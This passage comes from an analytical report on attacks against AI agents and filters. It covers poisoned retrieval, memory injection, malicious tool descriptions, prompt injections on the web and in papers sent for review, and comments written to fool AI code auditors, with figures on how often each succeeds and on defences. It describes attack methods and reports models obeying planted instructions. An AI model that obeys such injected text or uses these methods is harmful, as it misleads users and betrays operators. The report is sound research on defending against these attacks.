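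Truong-Le and colleagues sort the attacks into eight classes: prompt injection (57 attacks), manipulation of tools (70), poisoned memory and retrieval (34), attacks that spread between agents (18), backdoors (19), attacks on agents that operate a computer or write code (24), malicious add-ons and other supplied components (51), and manipulation of goals and plans (11). These figures count published attacks, not how often anyone uses them. They also depend on judgement, since two people coded the sources separately and only 164 of the 367 attacks that either of them listed were on both lists.

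### Poisoned retrieval

Many systems search a collection of documents before a language model answers a question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A program called a retriever converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers, selects the passages whose numbers best match the question's, and adds those passages to the model's input.

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who picks a question and a false answer, then adds five short texts to the collection the system retrieves from. The attacker cannot read the collection or query the model, and in the harder version does not know which retriever the system uses. However, the experiment assumes the attacker can add texts, for example by editing Wikipedia.

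A planted text works only if the retriever selects it and the model gives the false answer after reading it. Zou and colleagues wrote a separate part of the text for each step. The first part repeats the question, because the retriever selects text that resembles the question. The second is a short passage, written by a language model, that states the false answer as fact.

The experiment used 100 questions and a collection of about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. With five planted texts per question, the attack succeeded on 97% of questions, both with PaLM 2, Google's model at the time, and with GPT-4. Planted texts containing only the question succeeded on 3%, although the retriever nearly always selected them. Texts containing only the false passage succeeded on 69%, and on every question in a second set, so an attacker doesn't always need to include the question.

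This setup favoured the attacker because the retriever gave the model five passages and the attacker had planted five, so almost everything the model read was false. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that the method works only when planted texts outnumber correct ones among the retrieved passages, and proposes an attack that needs only one planted text, which describes the correct answer as outdated and presents the false one as the latest information.

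In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) tested the single-text attack on four systems built around the same model, GPT-5-mini. The retriever normally found correct evidence for each of the 921 questions, so the model had to choose between conflicting sources. The attacker knew the question and the correct answer but not how the system worked. For comparison, Korn also planted a false passage with no special wording.

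| System | Correct without an attack | Fooled by an ordinary false passage | Fooled by the crafted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search, ten passages | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agent that chooses its own searches | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Model that works through about 2,600 passages with code | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |
| Debate among ten models with one passage each | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% |

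The last two columns cover questions that the system answered correctly without an attack and for which it retrieved the planted text. All the systems used the same model, so the differences come from how each one gathers and compares evidence. The third system may have done better because it reasoned more carefully, or because one false passage among 2,600 has little influence. Korn could not separate the two explanations. The debate system often failed to answer even without an attack, and it differed from the original design, so its result is weak evidence about debate in general.

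A larger collection does not reliably protect a system. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) cites a reproduction of PoisonedRAG in which attack success fell as the collection grew from tens of documents to over a thousand. But Zou and colleagues reached 97% success with millions of passages. Success depends on how many passages could answer the same question, and there may be few for an obscure question, even in a large collection.

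Planted documents still mislead newer models. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports success rates of 46.7% against GPT-5.3, 60% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93.3% against Llama 4. All three rates are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests the sample per model may have been very small. In *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026), a single false write-up misled security agents based on Claude, GPT-5.3 and Gemini, though not on every task. When the attack failed, the agent had often read the write-up and rejected it. Newer Claude models resisted some false claims that older ones had accepted, but not others.

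#### When the scoring rule decides the result

Studies of poisoned retrieval usually count an attack as successful if the false answer appears anywhere in the model's reply, even if the reply quotes it only to reject it. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) checked the effect of this rule using Llama 3, a small open model from 2024, with one planted text per question. The false answer appeared in 60 of 100 replies, but a second model judged that only 35 replies endorsed it, with nine more uncertain.

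Counting every reply that contains the false answer can also hide the benefit of a defence. TrustRAG, which filters retrieved passages and tries to resolve conflicts between them, left that count at 60 because it removed the false answer from 20 replies and introduced it into 20 others. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 and confirmed 16 of the removals but only six of the introductions. In the other 14, the model mentioned the false answer while questioning it. When only replies that endorsed the false answer were counted, TrustRAG reduced the attack's successes from 35 to 11. Instructing the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence increased them from 35 to 61.

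Dahal and Xiong also tested a detector that looks for unusual retrieval scores. It caught 59 of 60 successful attacks when one of the five retrieved passages was false, but none when all five were false. A false passage's score probably looks unusual only when most of the other passages are true ones.

### Poisoned memory

An agent with long-term memory stores facts, preferences or records of past tasks and consults them in later conversations. An attacker has to get something into that store, which outsiders normally cannot edit.

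In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker only an ordinary user's access. Each agent they tested keeps one memory for all users and uses its records of similar past requests as examples. In the medical version, the attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data. The attacker asks about patient A and adds a false explanation that A's records have moved. The agent follows the explanation and stores both the question and its own reasoning. The attacker repeats this with shorter and shorter explanations, until the stored question looks ordinary but the reasoning stored with it still leads to patient B. When a real user later asks about patient A, the agent retrieves these records and imitates them.

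With agents based on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, 98.2% of the attacker's queries produced a malicious record, and 76.8% of later questions about the victim led to the false reasoning. The second rate ranged from 57.0% on one medical database to 98.9% in a simulated web shop.

The memories in these tests were small, starting with four records or none. In one medical setting, raising the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100 reduced the attack's success rate from 68.9% to 31.1%, but in two other settings the rate stayed above 80%. A busy service would have far more records, so these rates may overstate the danger there. Keeping a separate memory for each user would block the attack unless the attacker took over the victim's account.

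#### A document that writes to memory

Separate memories do not stop an attacker who can get the user to open a document. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) hid text in articles, contracts, code and other documents to make an assistant record a false fact about its user, such as a preference for a brand or a standing wish to upload files to a certain address. The attacker controls part of the document but cannot see the memory or take part in later conversations.

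The attack works only if the assistant stores the false fact, retrieves it in a later conversation and acts on it. Pulipaka and colleagues measured each step separately. The first two columns of results give the share of documents that led the assistant to store the false fact. The last column covers later tasks on a related subject in which an agent retrieved a planted instruction, and gives the share in which the agent acted on it.

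| Model | Stored a false preference or belief | Stored a false instruction for actions | Acted on it when retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

The system retrieved the planted instruction 94% to 98% of the time when the later task was related to it, but only 13% to 18% of the time when the task was unrelated. An attacker therefore does best by planting a false fact about something the user often does.

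The whole attack can succeed no more often than its weakest step. In related agent tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually obeyed the instruction once it was in memory, but multiplying the success rates of the steps gives only about 4% (6.5% × 94% × 60%). Across the six models, Pulipaka and colleagues report overall success rates from 3.0% to 66.0% for such tasks.

Part of the difference between models comes from the software around them. GPT-5.5 stored fewer false facts when the researchers ran it with the memory instructions and document format of Claude or Gemini. They also tried 25 attacks on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 worked on each. The attacks had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the result shows that they also work on real products, but not how often a new attack would work.

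Other experiments confirm that a model can read a planted memory without following it. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), one memory system retrieved the planted text for GPT-5.6 Luna on 72.21% of later tasks, and the model did what the attacker wanted on 46.26%. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the same memory system retrieved the text every time, but the model did what the attacker wanted on only 15.09%.

A model that refuses a planted instruction may still leave it in place, where it could mislead a different model that the operator installs later. In *Bad Memory* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 recognised a planted rule about brands and refused to follow it, but left it for the user to delete. Across several types of attack, planted rules survived into later sessions in 93.3% of trials with Opus 4.7, against 40.0% for GPT-5.5 and 23.3% for GPT-5.2. Each combination of model and attack type had only ten trials.

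#### Stopping the write

An agent that saves and recalls memories freely is more useful, but its memory is easier to poison. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compared two agents and found that Hermes was much more vulnerable than OpenClaw. Hermes follows vague rules when deciding what to save, and it loads its saved memory into its standing instructions at the start of each session.

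Pulipaka and colleagues tried to keep false preferences out of memory by telling assistants not to form memories from outside documents. Their best-tuned instructions reduced the share of false preferences stored from 99.8% to 1.2% for GPT-5.5 and from 95.0% to 6.2% for Kimi K2.6. When they let the attacker adapt to the new instructions, the rates rose to 15.2% for GPT-5.5 and 64.6% for Kimi K2.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stored no false preferences in either case.

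Dong and colleagues instead used GPT-4o to screen queries. With a prompt written for their medical attack, it caught 131 of 135 malicious queries on one medical database but none of 135 in the web shop. With a general prompt, it caught 53 of the malicious web shop queries, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries on the medical database, too many for the filter to be practical in a hospital.

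### Misleading tool descriptions

An agent chooses a tool by reading a description that the tool's maker wrote. Many tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard under which a server sends the agent each tool's name, purpose and required inputs. The agent's program usually places this text in the model's input before the model chooses a tool, so a description can influence the agent even if the agent never runs that tool.

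An attacker can praise a tool in its description so that the agent prefers it to a competitor's, or add an instruction there that makes the agent misuse another, legitimate tool. For example, the description of a currency converter could include an instruction to attach the customer's file to every request. The attacker needs no access to the model or the conversation, but the operator has to connect the tool. A tool can also change after passing inspection, which Truong-Le and colleagues call a rug pull.

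Of the 70 attacks in the review's tool class, 53 take effect when the agent selects or runs a tool. *MCPTox*, a benchmark by Wang, Gao and colleagues, planted malicious descriptions among tools from 45 real MCP servers and tested 20 models. The attack succeeded in 72.8% of cases against OpenAI's o1-mini, from 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%. An attack can also fail without a refusal if the agent ignores the instruction or carries it out incorrectly. These results are weak evidence about models released in 2026, because their developers have trained them more heavily to resist injected text.

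Truong-Le and colleagues rate two defences from another study of false tool descriptions. Filtering with LlamaGuard, a model that screens text for harmful content, gave limited protection. Asking the agent to review and correct its own behaviour gave partial protection, but the correction may come after the harmful action. An operator can at least store a copy of each approved description and block the tool if the text changes. That would stop a rug pull that changes the description, but not one that changes only the tool's code.

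### Spread from one agent to another

In a system of several agents, one might read incoming mail, a second plan the work and a third make payments. Each agent takes the previous one's output as input, so an attacker only has to reach the first, provided that the hostile text survives each hand-over. One type of attack tells the agent to copy the whole text into its output, so that it spreads like a computer virus. Another splits the malicious instruction into parts that look harmless until the system combines them.

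The text is more likely to spread when more agents read each message. If an infected agent writes to n others and each adopts the instruction with probability p, it infects n × p of them on average. With five readers and p = 10%, the average is 0.5 and the attack soon dies out. At p = 30%, the average is 1.5 and the number of newly infected agents grows at each step, reaching about five times the initial number after four steps. When each agent passes the text to only one other, the chance that it gets through falls with each hand-over. If each of three hand-overs succeeds half the time, the last agent receives the text in 12.5% of cases.

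The evidence here is much thinner than for retrieval or memory. The review found 18 such attacks in 12 papers and does not report how often they succeed against current models. Attack success rates against recent models were low in red-team tests, which suggests that a typical injection would rarely spread. But an agent may trust a message from another agent it works with more than an unfamiliar web page. Agents that run on the same model also share its weaknesses, so a text that deceives the first is more likely than average to deceive the next.

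### A plan that untrusted text cannot change

The defences so far rely on someone or something recognising the hostile text. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) propose in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, assumes that the model reading the text may be deceived and limits what the deception can achieve. Suppose an employee asks an agent to e-mail a damage report to the garage named in an invoice:

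1. One model, the planner, sees the employee's request but never the invoice. It writes a short program that reads the invoice, extracts the garage's address and sends the report there.
2. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs this plan step by step. When the plan needs a value from the invoice, the interpreter asks a second model, which can read the invoice but has no tools.
3. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may see it. The labels follow a value into anything computed from it, so it records that the address came from the invoice.
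4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against rules written in advance. One rule might allow damage reports to go only to garages on the insurer's list. If the address is not on the list, the interpreter blocks the e-mail or asks the employee.

An instruction hidden in the invoice to make a payment has no effect, because the plan contains no payment and the second model cannot make one. A different hidden instruction could still make the second model return the attacker's address instead of the garage's. The plan would stay the same but contain false data, so the design also needs the rules in step 4.

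On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the defence. Some of the loss is inherent in the design, because the planner is not allowed to read e-mails and so cannot write the steps when a user asks the agent to do whatever an e-mail requests.

CaMeL's guarantee covers which actions the agent takes and where data may go, but not whether the data is true. If the invoice claims twice the real cost of a repair, CaMeL will extract the false amount and pass it to any step allowed to use it. A poisoned passage that contains a false fact but no instruction could likewise end up in a summary. The rules can also be wrong. If an insurer lets reports go to any address in its customer database, a fraudster who is a customer could still receive them.

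### Least privilege and human approval

Least privilege means giving an agent only the tools and data that its task requires. An agent without a payment tool cannot make a payment, however persuasive the text it reads, so this protection does not weaken when attackers improve. But an agent that pays claims needs the payment tool. The operator can limit the amount or the recipients, but an attacker can still profit within those limits. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely tested restrictions on tools against attacks through memory. It found that GPT-5.5 stored the attacker's address in 37 of 40 runs. The stored address would do little harm if the agent could send data only to approved addresses.

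An operator can let an agent keep a powerful tool but require a person to approve each use. This protects the operator only if the person notices a bad request. Truong-Le and colleagues warn that a deceived agent may give a misleading reason for an action, or divide a harmful task into steps that each look harmless. The evidence that people miss such requests is mostly indirect. A person who approves a payment from an agent's summary, like the yacht captain who trusted his display, relies on information that an attacker may have falsified.

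A request can also leave out the information that would reveal the attack. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built pop-ups that showed an ordinary notice, such as a request to sign in again, above a button whose harmful destination did not appear on the screen. After up to ten rounds of feedback from the defence, these attacks reached their final goal an average of about 92% of the time across 21 defended configurations of web agents. The study tested automated defences, but a person who approved the click from a screenshot would lack the same information.

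An attacker may be able to start an AI assistant's task without deceiving the user. In July 2026, the security firm Manifold Security reported that any installed browser extension could forge the click that starts one of nine built-in tasks in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant did not check that the click came from a person. According to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), another extension could use this flaw to make the assistant read the user's e-mail and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, and as critical if the user had allowed the assistant to act without asking. Requiring approval therefore gave some protection even after a forged click.

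Least privilege is safer for actions that an agent never needs, because it does not depend on anyone paying attention. Human approval is better suited to rare actions that could do serious harm. A person who has to approve hundreds of harmless requests for each hostile one will soon approve requests out of habit.

How well most defences work is unknown. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 pairs in which a source links a particular safeguard to a particular attack, but only 278 (42%) had been tested directly. They rated the protection as strong in 32 of the tested pairs, partial in 107 and limited in 139. Untested safeguards may still work, and the ratings involve judgement, but tests have shown strong protection for fewer than one in twenty of the 660 pairs. Safeguards are scarcest for the period after an attack has succeeded. Of the 452 safeguards, 14 repair a corrupted system, for example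 by cleaning its memory, and two help the operator recover afterwards.

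## Measurements of attacks on the public web and against deployed filters

In the experiments so far, researchers wrote the attacks and chose the targets. Web scans and security companies' records show what other people have planted. A scan counts attempts, which are pages containing text meant to redirect a model. Running the text on a model shows whether the attempt would work on that model. Proving harm requires identifying a victim whose system read the text, followed it and caused a loss. Reports about attacks "in the wild" often give only the number of attempts.

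### Eight pages in a million

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half contained 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). A program looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as ways of telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions.

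The search produced 27,860 matches, and more than half were false alarms, such as tutorials, code examples and news articles about prompt injection. Two reviewers grouped matches with the same wording and position, inspected typical pages from each group and judged the remaining cases one by one. They divided the matches between them and cross-checked a random 200 from each share. The researchers accepted every match in an HTTP header without further review because these phrases have no ordinary use there. A server sends headers along with a page, but browsers do not display them.

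The reviewers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages of the archive. The researchers found more through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet, which brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. They obtained the extra pages by searching for the suspicious phrases, so nobody knows how many clean pages those pages should be compared with. Only the Common Crawl part can be used to estimate prevalence:

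9,676 pages ÷ 1,200 million URLs ≈ 8.1 pages per million

The affected pages were on 285 hosts, or about 11.5 per million. These hosts averaged 34 affected pages each, because a site owner who adds one header to a whole site can produce thousands of injections. Many owners also use the same wording, and 54 of the 363 templates in the full collection account for 95% of injections.

These figures are lower bounds. The search could miss unusual wording, other languages and text inside images, and the archive leaves out most social media. A site can also show an injection only to AI agents. Some sites already tell agents apart from people. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) found 136 sites that labelled the archive's crawler as an AI bot.

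Most of the injections were not new. The Internet Archive had copies of most affected pages from a year earlier, and 66% of those copies already contained an injection. Of the copies from three months earlier, 93% did.

### Site owners who want to be left alone

In the Common Crawl part of the collection, site operators had planted 80.6% of the injections themselves. Another 17.6% were in material that customers had placed on a platform, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in comments and other user contributions. Khodayari and colleagues inferred the purpose of each injection from its wording. The table covers the full collection, and its rows overlap because one injection can have several purposes.

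| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the model's output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, a source or a person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

The researchers class disruption as offensive, but some of it is probably self-defence. The most common template is an instruction to return random numbers, and one version adds conditions for any company that trains a model on the site's content. The owner of such a site may want to spoil the data for companies that copy it without permission. Injections meant to reveal an AI often contain an instruction to use a certain word in the reply, which can help an employer, for example, recognise automated job applications.

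Few of the injections would do serious damage even if a model obeyed them. Only 157, about 1% of the total, contained commands to delete files or database tables or do similar damage. The 48 that promoted a job candidate could be more valuable to the people who wrote them, because an employer's screening system might act on them without anyone noticing.

About 87% of the injections were invisible to a human visitor. Roughly half were in HTTP headers, and others were in comments in the page's code or in text that was tiny, covered by another element or the same colour as the background.

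### When models read the planted text

To find out how many of these attempts would work, Khodayari and colleagues randomly selected 100 different injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. An injection counted as successful if the model followed it instead of the request for a summary.

| Format of the page | Model followed the injection | Model gave no usable answer |
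|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot of the page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full server response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Across all formats, the injections succeeded in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. The highest rate was 8%, for the three smallest models reading plain text. The rate for the two closed models, one of which was GPT-5.4, was 0.6%.

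Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference between formats to the clues each one preserves. HTML code shows that a sentence sits in a comment or has a font size of zero, which suggests that it is not part of the article. Conversion to plain text removes these clues, so the injection looks like any other sentence. Errors also lowered some of the rates, because long inputs exceeded the capacity of some models. But leaving out the failed trials would raise the rate for HTML only from 1.1% to about 1.4%, so the errors explain little of the difference from plain text.

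The plain-text rate may understate the risk from injections that reach a model. Converting a page to plain text normally discards headers and code comments, so some of the 100 injections probably never reached the models in that format.

With injections on 8.1 pages per million and a plain-text success rate of 3.9%, roughly one page in three million would change a model's summary. This estimate treats all injections as equally common and the agent's visits as random, but real visits are not random, and injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites.

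The trials do not show what a deceived agent would do next, because the models had no tools. A changed summary might contain nothing worse than random numbers. An attacker who adapted the text to a particular agent, as the red-team competitors did, would do better than these site owners, who wrote one fixed text for every visitor.

The closed models flagged the injection in 25.1% of trials and the small models in 4.8%. In six trials, a model identified the injection but still followed it.

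### Scans by Google and security companies

In April 2026, Google published a search of several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages. It first looked for typical phrases, then used its Gemini model to classify whether the text was out of place, and finally had people check the results. As in the academic study, most of the initial matches were educational material.

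Google's categories were similar too: pranks, guidance for AI summaries, self-promotion, efforts to keep agents away, and a small number of malicious attempts to steal data or delete files. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. Google found no significant use of the advanced methods security researchers published in 2025. Most authors seemed to be experimenting or joking.

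Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the number of cases, and an increase from 25 to 33 would also be 32%. The rise suggests growing interest in prompt injection, but it does not show whether any agent followed the injected instructions. Google also announced a separate study of social media, where an attacker can place text in front of agents without owning a website.

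In the same week, the security company Forcepoint described ten injections on live websites. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* mentions one with a payment link, a fixed sum of $5,000 and instructions for completing the transfer. This injection was clearly meant to steal money, but it is not evidence that an agent ever paid. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint took wording shared between sites as a sign of organised tools.

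Andrews, whose employer, Signals Corps, sells security for agents, examined only HTTP headers. She scanned 217 million responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 edition, and found 7,959 sites with a header written for AI systems. Nearly all of these headers only pointed to another resource. Thirty sites sent injection attempts, and 22 of those were pranks. Her results cannot show whether injections had become rarer since October 2025, because she counted sites rather than pages and used a smaller sample.

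She also tested three Claude models in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. By default, they noticed the instructions in her test headers and did not act on them. When the user's request told them to follow the site's directions, they did so in seven of nine runs. The sample is small, but the result shows that a harmless-looking request can lead a model to follow instructions it would not otherwise act on.

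#### Files written for agents

Many sites now offer a file called llms.txt, which describes the site for language models. Common Crawl collected 584,107 of these files for *What is actually inside llms.txt*. Search Engine Journal reports that ten of them, about 17 per million, matched the strictest test for injected instructions. Signals Corps found two attempts among 113,457 sites, which is nearly the same rate, but with so few cases the agreement could be a coincidence.

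These files may create more risk through their owners' mistakes. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes a scan of 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors and other large companies. On 120 sites, an llms.txt file or its longer version pointed to a software package or domain name that nobody had registered. An attacker could register the name and use it to supply hostile code. Researchers registered a handful of the names with packages that would contact their server when run, and a machine contacted the server within an hour.

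The 120 sites were opportunities for an attack rather than attempted attacks, because their owners did not intend to deceive anyone. The response to the researchers' server is still stronger evidence than a count of hostile phrases, because a computer outside the laboratory ran the code.

### What security companies' records add

Security companies also have telemetry, which is data their products collect from customers' networks. This data can include pages that public archives miss. But these companies sell protection against the attacks they describe, and they choose which figures to publish.

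*Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, gives a percentage breakdown of the aims of attacks placed in web pages. The most common aim was to make a model produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). Because the report gives no totals, readers cannot calculate how often a customer's agent would encounter a page containing an attack.

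Unit 42's share for data destruction is far higher than the 1% of destructive commands in Khodayari and colleagues' collection. The two collections also differ in how often injections were hidden. Unit 42 classed 37.8% of its cases as visible plain text, whereas only 236 of the 15,387 injections in the academic study were clearly visible on the page. The company's products may encounter different sites, or its analysts may count differently.

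Unit 42 also rates severity by what the attacker intended rather than by what would happen. An instruction on a web page for a model to delete its database therefore counts as critical, even if no model would follow it or had access to a database. This is a reasonable way to decide what to investigate first, but a high share of "critical" cases does not mean a high level of harm.

One case from July 2026 comes closer to measuring all three quantities. The security company Zscaler found a website that claimed to offer a software library and contained hidden instructions for agents to pay a small licence fee in cryptocurrency. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports what the company learned:

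- **Attempts:** Zscaler linked the site to a GitHub account with ten repositories tied to malicious websites of this kind.
- **Attempts that would work:** In an isolated test with a payment tool, four of 26 models paid, or 15% of models. They included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.
- **Harm:** The attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the sum that the site requested.

The wallet therefore gives no evidence that this site deceived an agent. Zscaler suspects that the attacker chose sums of $1 to $5 to stay within agents' spending limits and avoid suspicion. If so, victims might not notice the loss, and the absence of complaints would be weak evidence that the attack failed.

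### Hidden instructions to reviewers of scientific papers

Some researchers who review papers for journals and conferences paste them into a language model, so an author can hide instructions for the model in the text. In mid-2025, readers found such instructions in papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before or alongside formal review. *Publish to Perish* (2025) quotes an instruction, printed in white at the end of a paper, to give only a positive review.

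An audit in July 2025 found 18 papers with concealed instructions, according to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026). *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists examples by type. At least ten were demands for a positive review, three were instructions to recommend acceptance, and a more elaborate one specified which strengths to praise. That paper calls its count a lower bound, not an estimate of how common the practice is. The count would miss authors who used unusual wording or removed the instruction before anyone looked.

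Such instructions have worked in experiments. In studies cited by *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, hidden text led several AI review systems to give higher ratings and report fewer weaknesses. *ChatGPT* (2025) describes a test on 26 rejected conference papers and four commercial models, in which carefully crafted instructions reliably changed the tone of the review or disrupted it. The researchers wrote those instructions themselves, so the results do not show how often the cruder ones found on arXiv succeed.

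Authors may be able to raise AI review scores without hidden text. In another experiment, rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised scores by an average of 0.45 points. A conference can search a file for white text, but it can hardly forbid a writing style that a model scores higher.

A hidden instruction can change a decision only if a reviewer gives the file to a model, the model follows the instruction, and the editors rely on the result. None of the counts shows that a paper was accepted because of a hidden instruction. The organisers of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, declared in July 2025 that hiding such an instruction to obtain a favourable review is scientific misconduct. *When AI reviews science* (2026) reports plans to withdraw several of the papers from arXiv and other sites.

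According to the same article, the AAAI 2026 conference added one review by a language model to two human reviews in its first round. An official model is a more predictable target for authors than a reviewer who might secretly use a chatbot. The two human reviews limit the damage, provided the reviewers did not also consult a model.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

A propagandist who wants to influence a chatbot can publish false stories and wait for the chatbot to learn from them or find them in a web search. The main test case has become the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. The sites produce huge numbers of articles but attract few human readers, which led some researchers to suspect that the articles are meant for AI systems. These researchers call the tactic "LLM grooming".

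NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots in an audit published in March 2025. It chose 15 false claims that the network had spread and asked about each in three ways: neutrally, with a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a user who wanted help spreading it. The chatbots repeated the false claims in about a third of their answers. NewsGuard concluded that the network had infected Western AI tools with propaganda. It sells data on unreliable sources to AI companies, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

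Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), by contrast, found little evidence that the Pravda network had manipulated the models. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, they put their own questions to four popular chatbots. About 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and about 8% referred to a Pravda site. These references appeared mainly where reliable sources had published little on the subject, so the researchers blame gaps in the available information, which they call data voids.

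The choice of questions may explain much of the difference between the Harvard study's 5% and NewsGuard's one third. NewsGuard asked only about claims the network had promoted, and some of its questions invited the false answer. Its result is informative about users who ask about those claims but overstates how often an ordinary user would receive propaganda. The Harvard study was small, and different questions could have produced a different rate.

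Neither study can establish why a chatbot gave a false answer. To do so, researchers would need to compare the same chatbot with and without the network's articles in its training data and search results. The two explanations could also both be true. The experiments with poisoned retrieval showed that planted documents succeed most easily when few others answer the same question, so propagandists may be exploiting information gaps. Filling the gaps with reliable articles would help in either case.

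The studies measure whether chatbots repeated false claims, not whether users believed them. For the same reason, the number of articles the network publishes is a poor measure of its influence.

### Getting past advertising, code and phishing filters

Some attacks target a filter that decides what other people will see. In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a scam page that advertised military glasses at a fake discount. Its code contained 24 injection attempts aimed at an AI system that reviews advertisements. The attacker repeated the demand for approval in invisible text, in several languages, in encoded form and in a script that assembled it only after the page had loaded. If a security tool removed some versions, another might still reach the reviewing model.

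Unit 42 describes the case as the first real-world bypass of an AI advertisement review, but also says it knows of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a deployed reviewer. The page therefore counts only as an elaborate attempt at evasion.

Cloudflare, a company that runs websites and programs on its network for other businesses, found a similar attempt in March 2026. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes customers who used the company's service to run hidden internet connections. In one script, they included thousands of lines of comments in several languages to assure any AI auditor that the code was harmless. Cloudflare's analysts caught the script because they noticed the comments during routine checks.

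Cloudflare then inserted such comments into 100 scripts it knew to be malicious or abusive and showed the scripts to seven models. The table gives the share of scripts that the models recognised as malicious.

| Condition | Detected |
|---|---|
| No added comments, average | 67.3% |
| Comments make up less than 1% of the file | 53.3% |
| Comments make up more than 25% of the file | 99% |
| File smaller than 500 kilobytes | Nearly 100% |
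| File larger than 3 megabytes | 12% to 18% |

A few reassuring comments helped the attacker, but a large number exposed the script as malicious. One of the cheaper models detected 90% of the scripts when they had no comments and 67% when they had 20. Cloudflare recommends deleting all comments before a model reads the code, which removes the deceptive text without anyone having to recognise it.

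File size mattered far more than the comments. An attacker could hide a few malicious lines in a large, legitimate software library, and the models either could not read the whole file or overlooked the relevant part. Size may also explain some of the apparent effect of sparse comments, since 20 comments make up less than 1% of a file only if the file is large, and the models did badly on large files anyway.

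The test included no harmless scripts, so it did not measure how many legitimate customers the models would have blocked. A filter that labels everything malicious would have scored 100%. Cloudflare also tested the models by themselves, not the full system that protects its network. Some of the most capable models responded to 1,000 comments with garbled text or a refusal instead of a verdict. If an operator blocks only scripts clearly judged "malicious", these responses let the attacker through, just as a wrong verdict would.

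Phishing pages, which imitate a bank or another company to steal passwords, provide older evidence that simple methods are enough. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, examined phishing pages that had caused trouble for a security company's deployed detector. The detector used machine learning to compare a page's appearance with that of known brands. The criminals had blurred, cropped or partly covered logos, or changed the lettering of a company's name. These changes could stop the detector from identifying a brand that a visitor would still recognise.

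Such edits are adversarial examples in the broad sense, though making them requires no mathematics or access to the model. They support the objection to small pixel limits, since a blurred logo differs from the original by far more than eight brightness levels. They also suggest that a company can improve its detector by training it on damaged logos before addressing computed changes that people cannot see.

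The researchers started from pages that the detector had already had difficulty classifying, so their study shows how evasion happens but not how often. To calculate a rate, the company would also need to know how many phishing pages the detector had stopped and how many it had missed without anyone noticing. Even that rate would not measure losses, because a page that passes the filter causes none until someone enters a password.

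## Documented incidents

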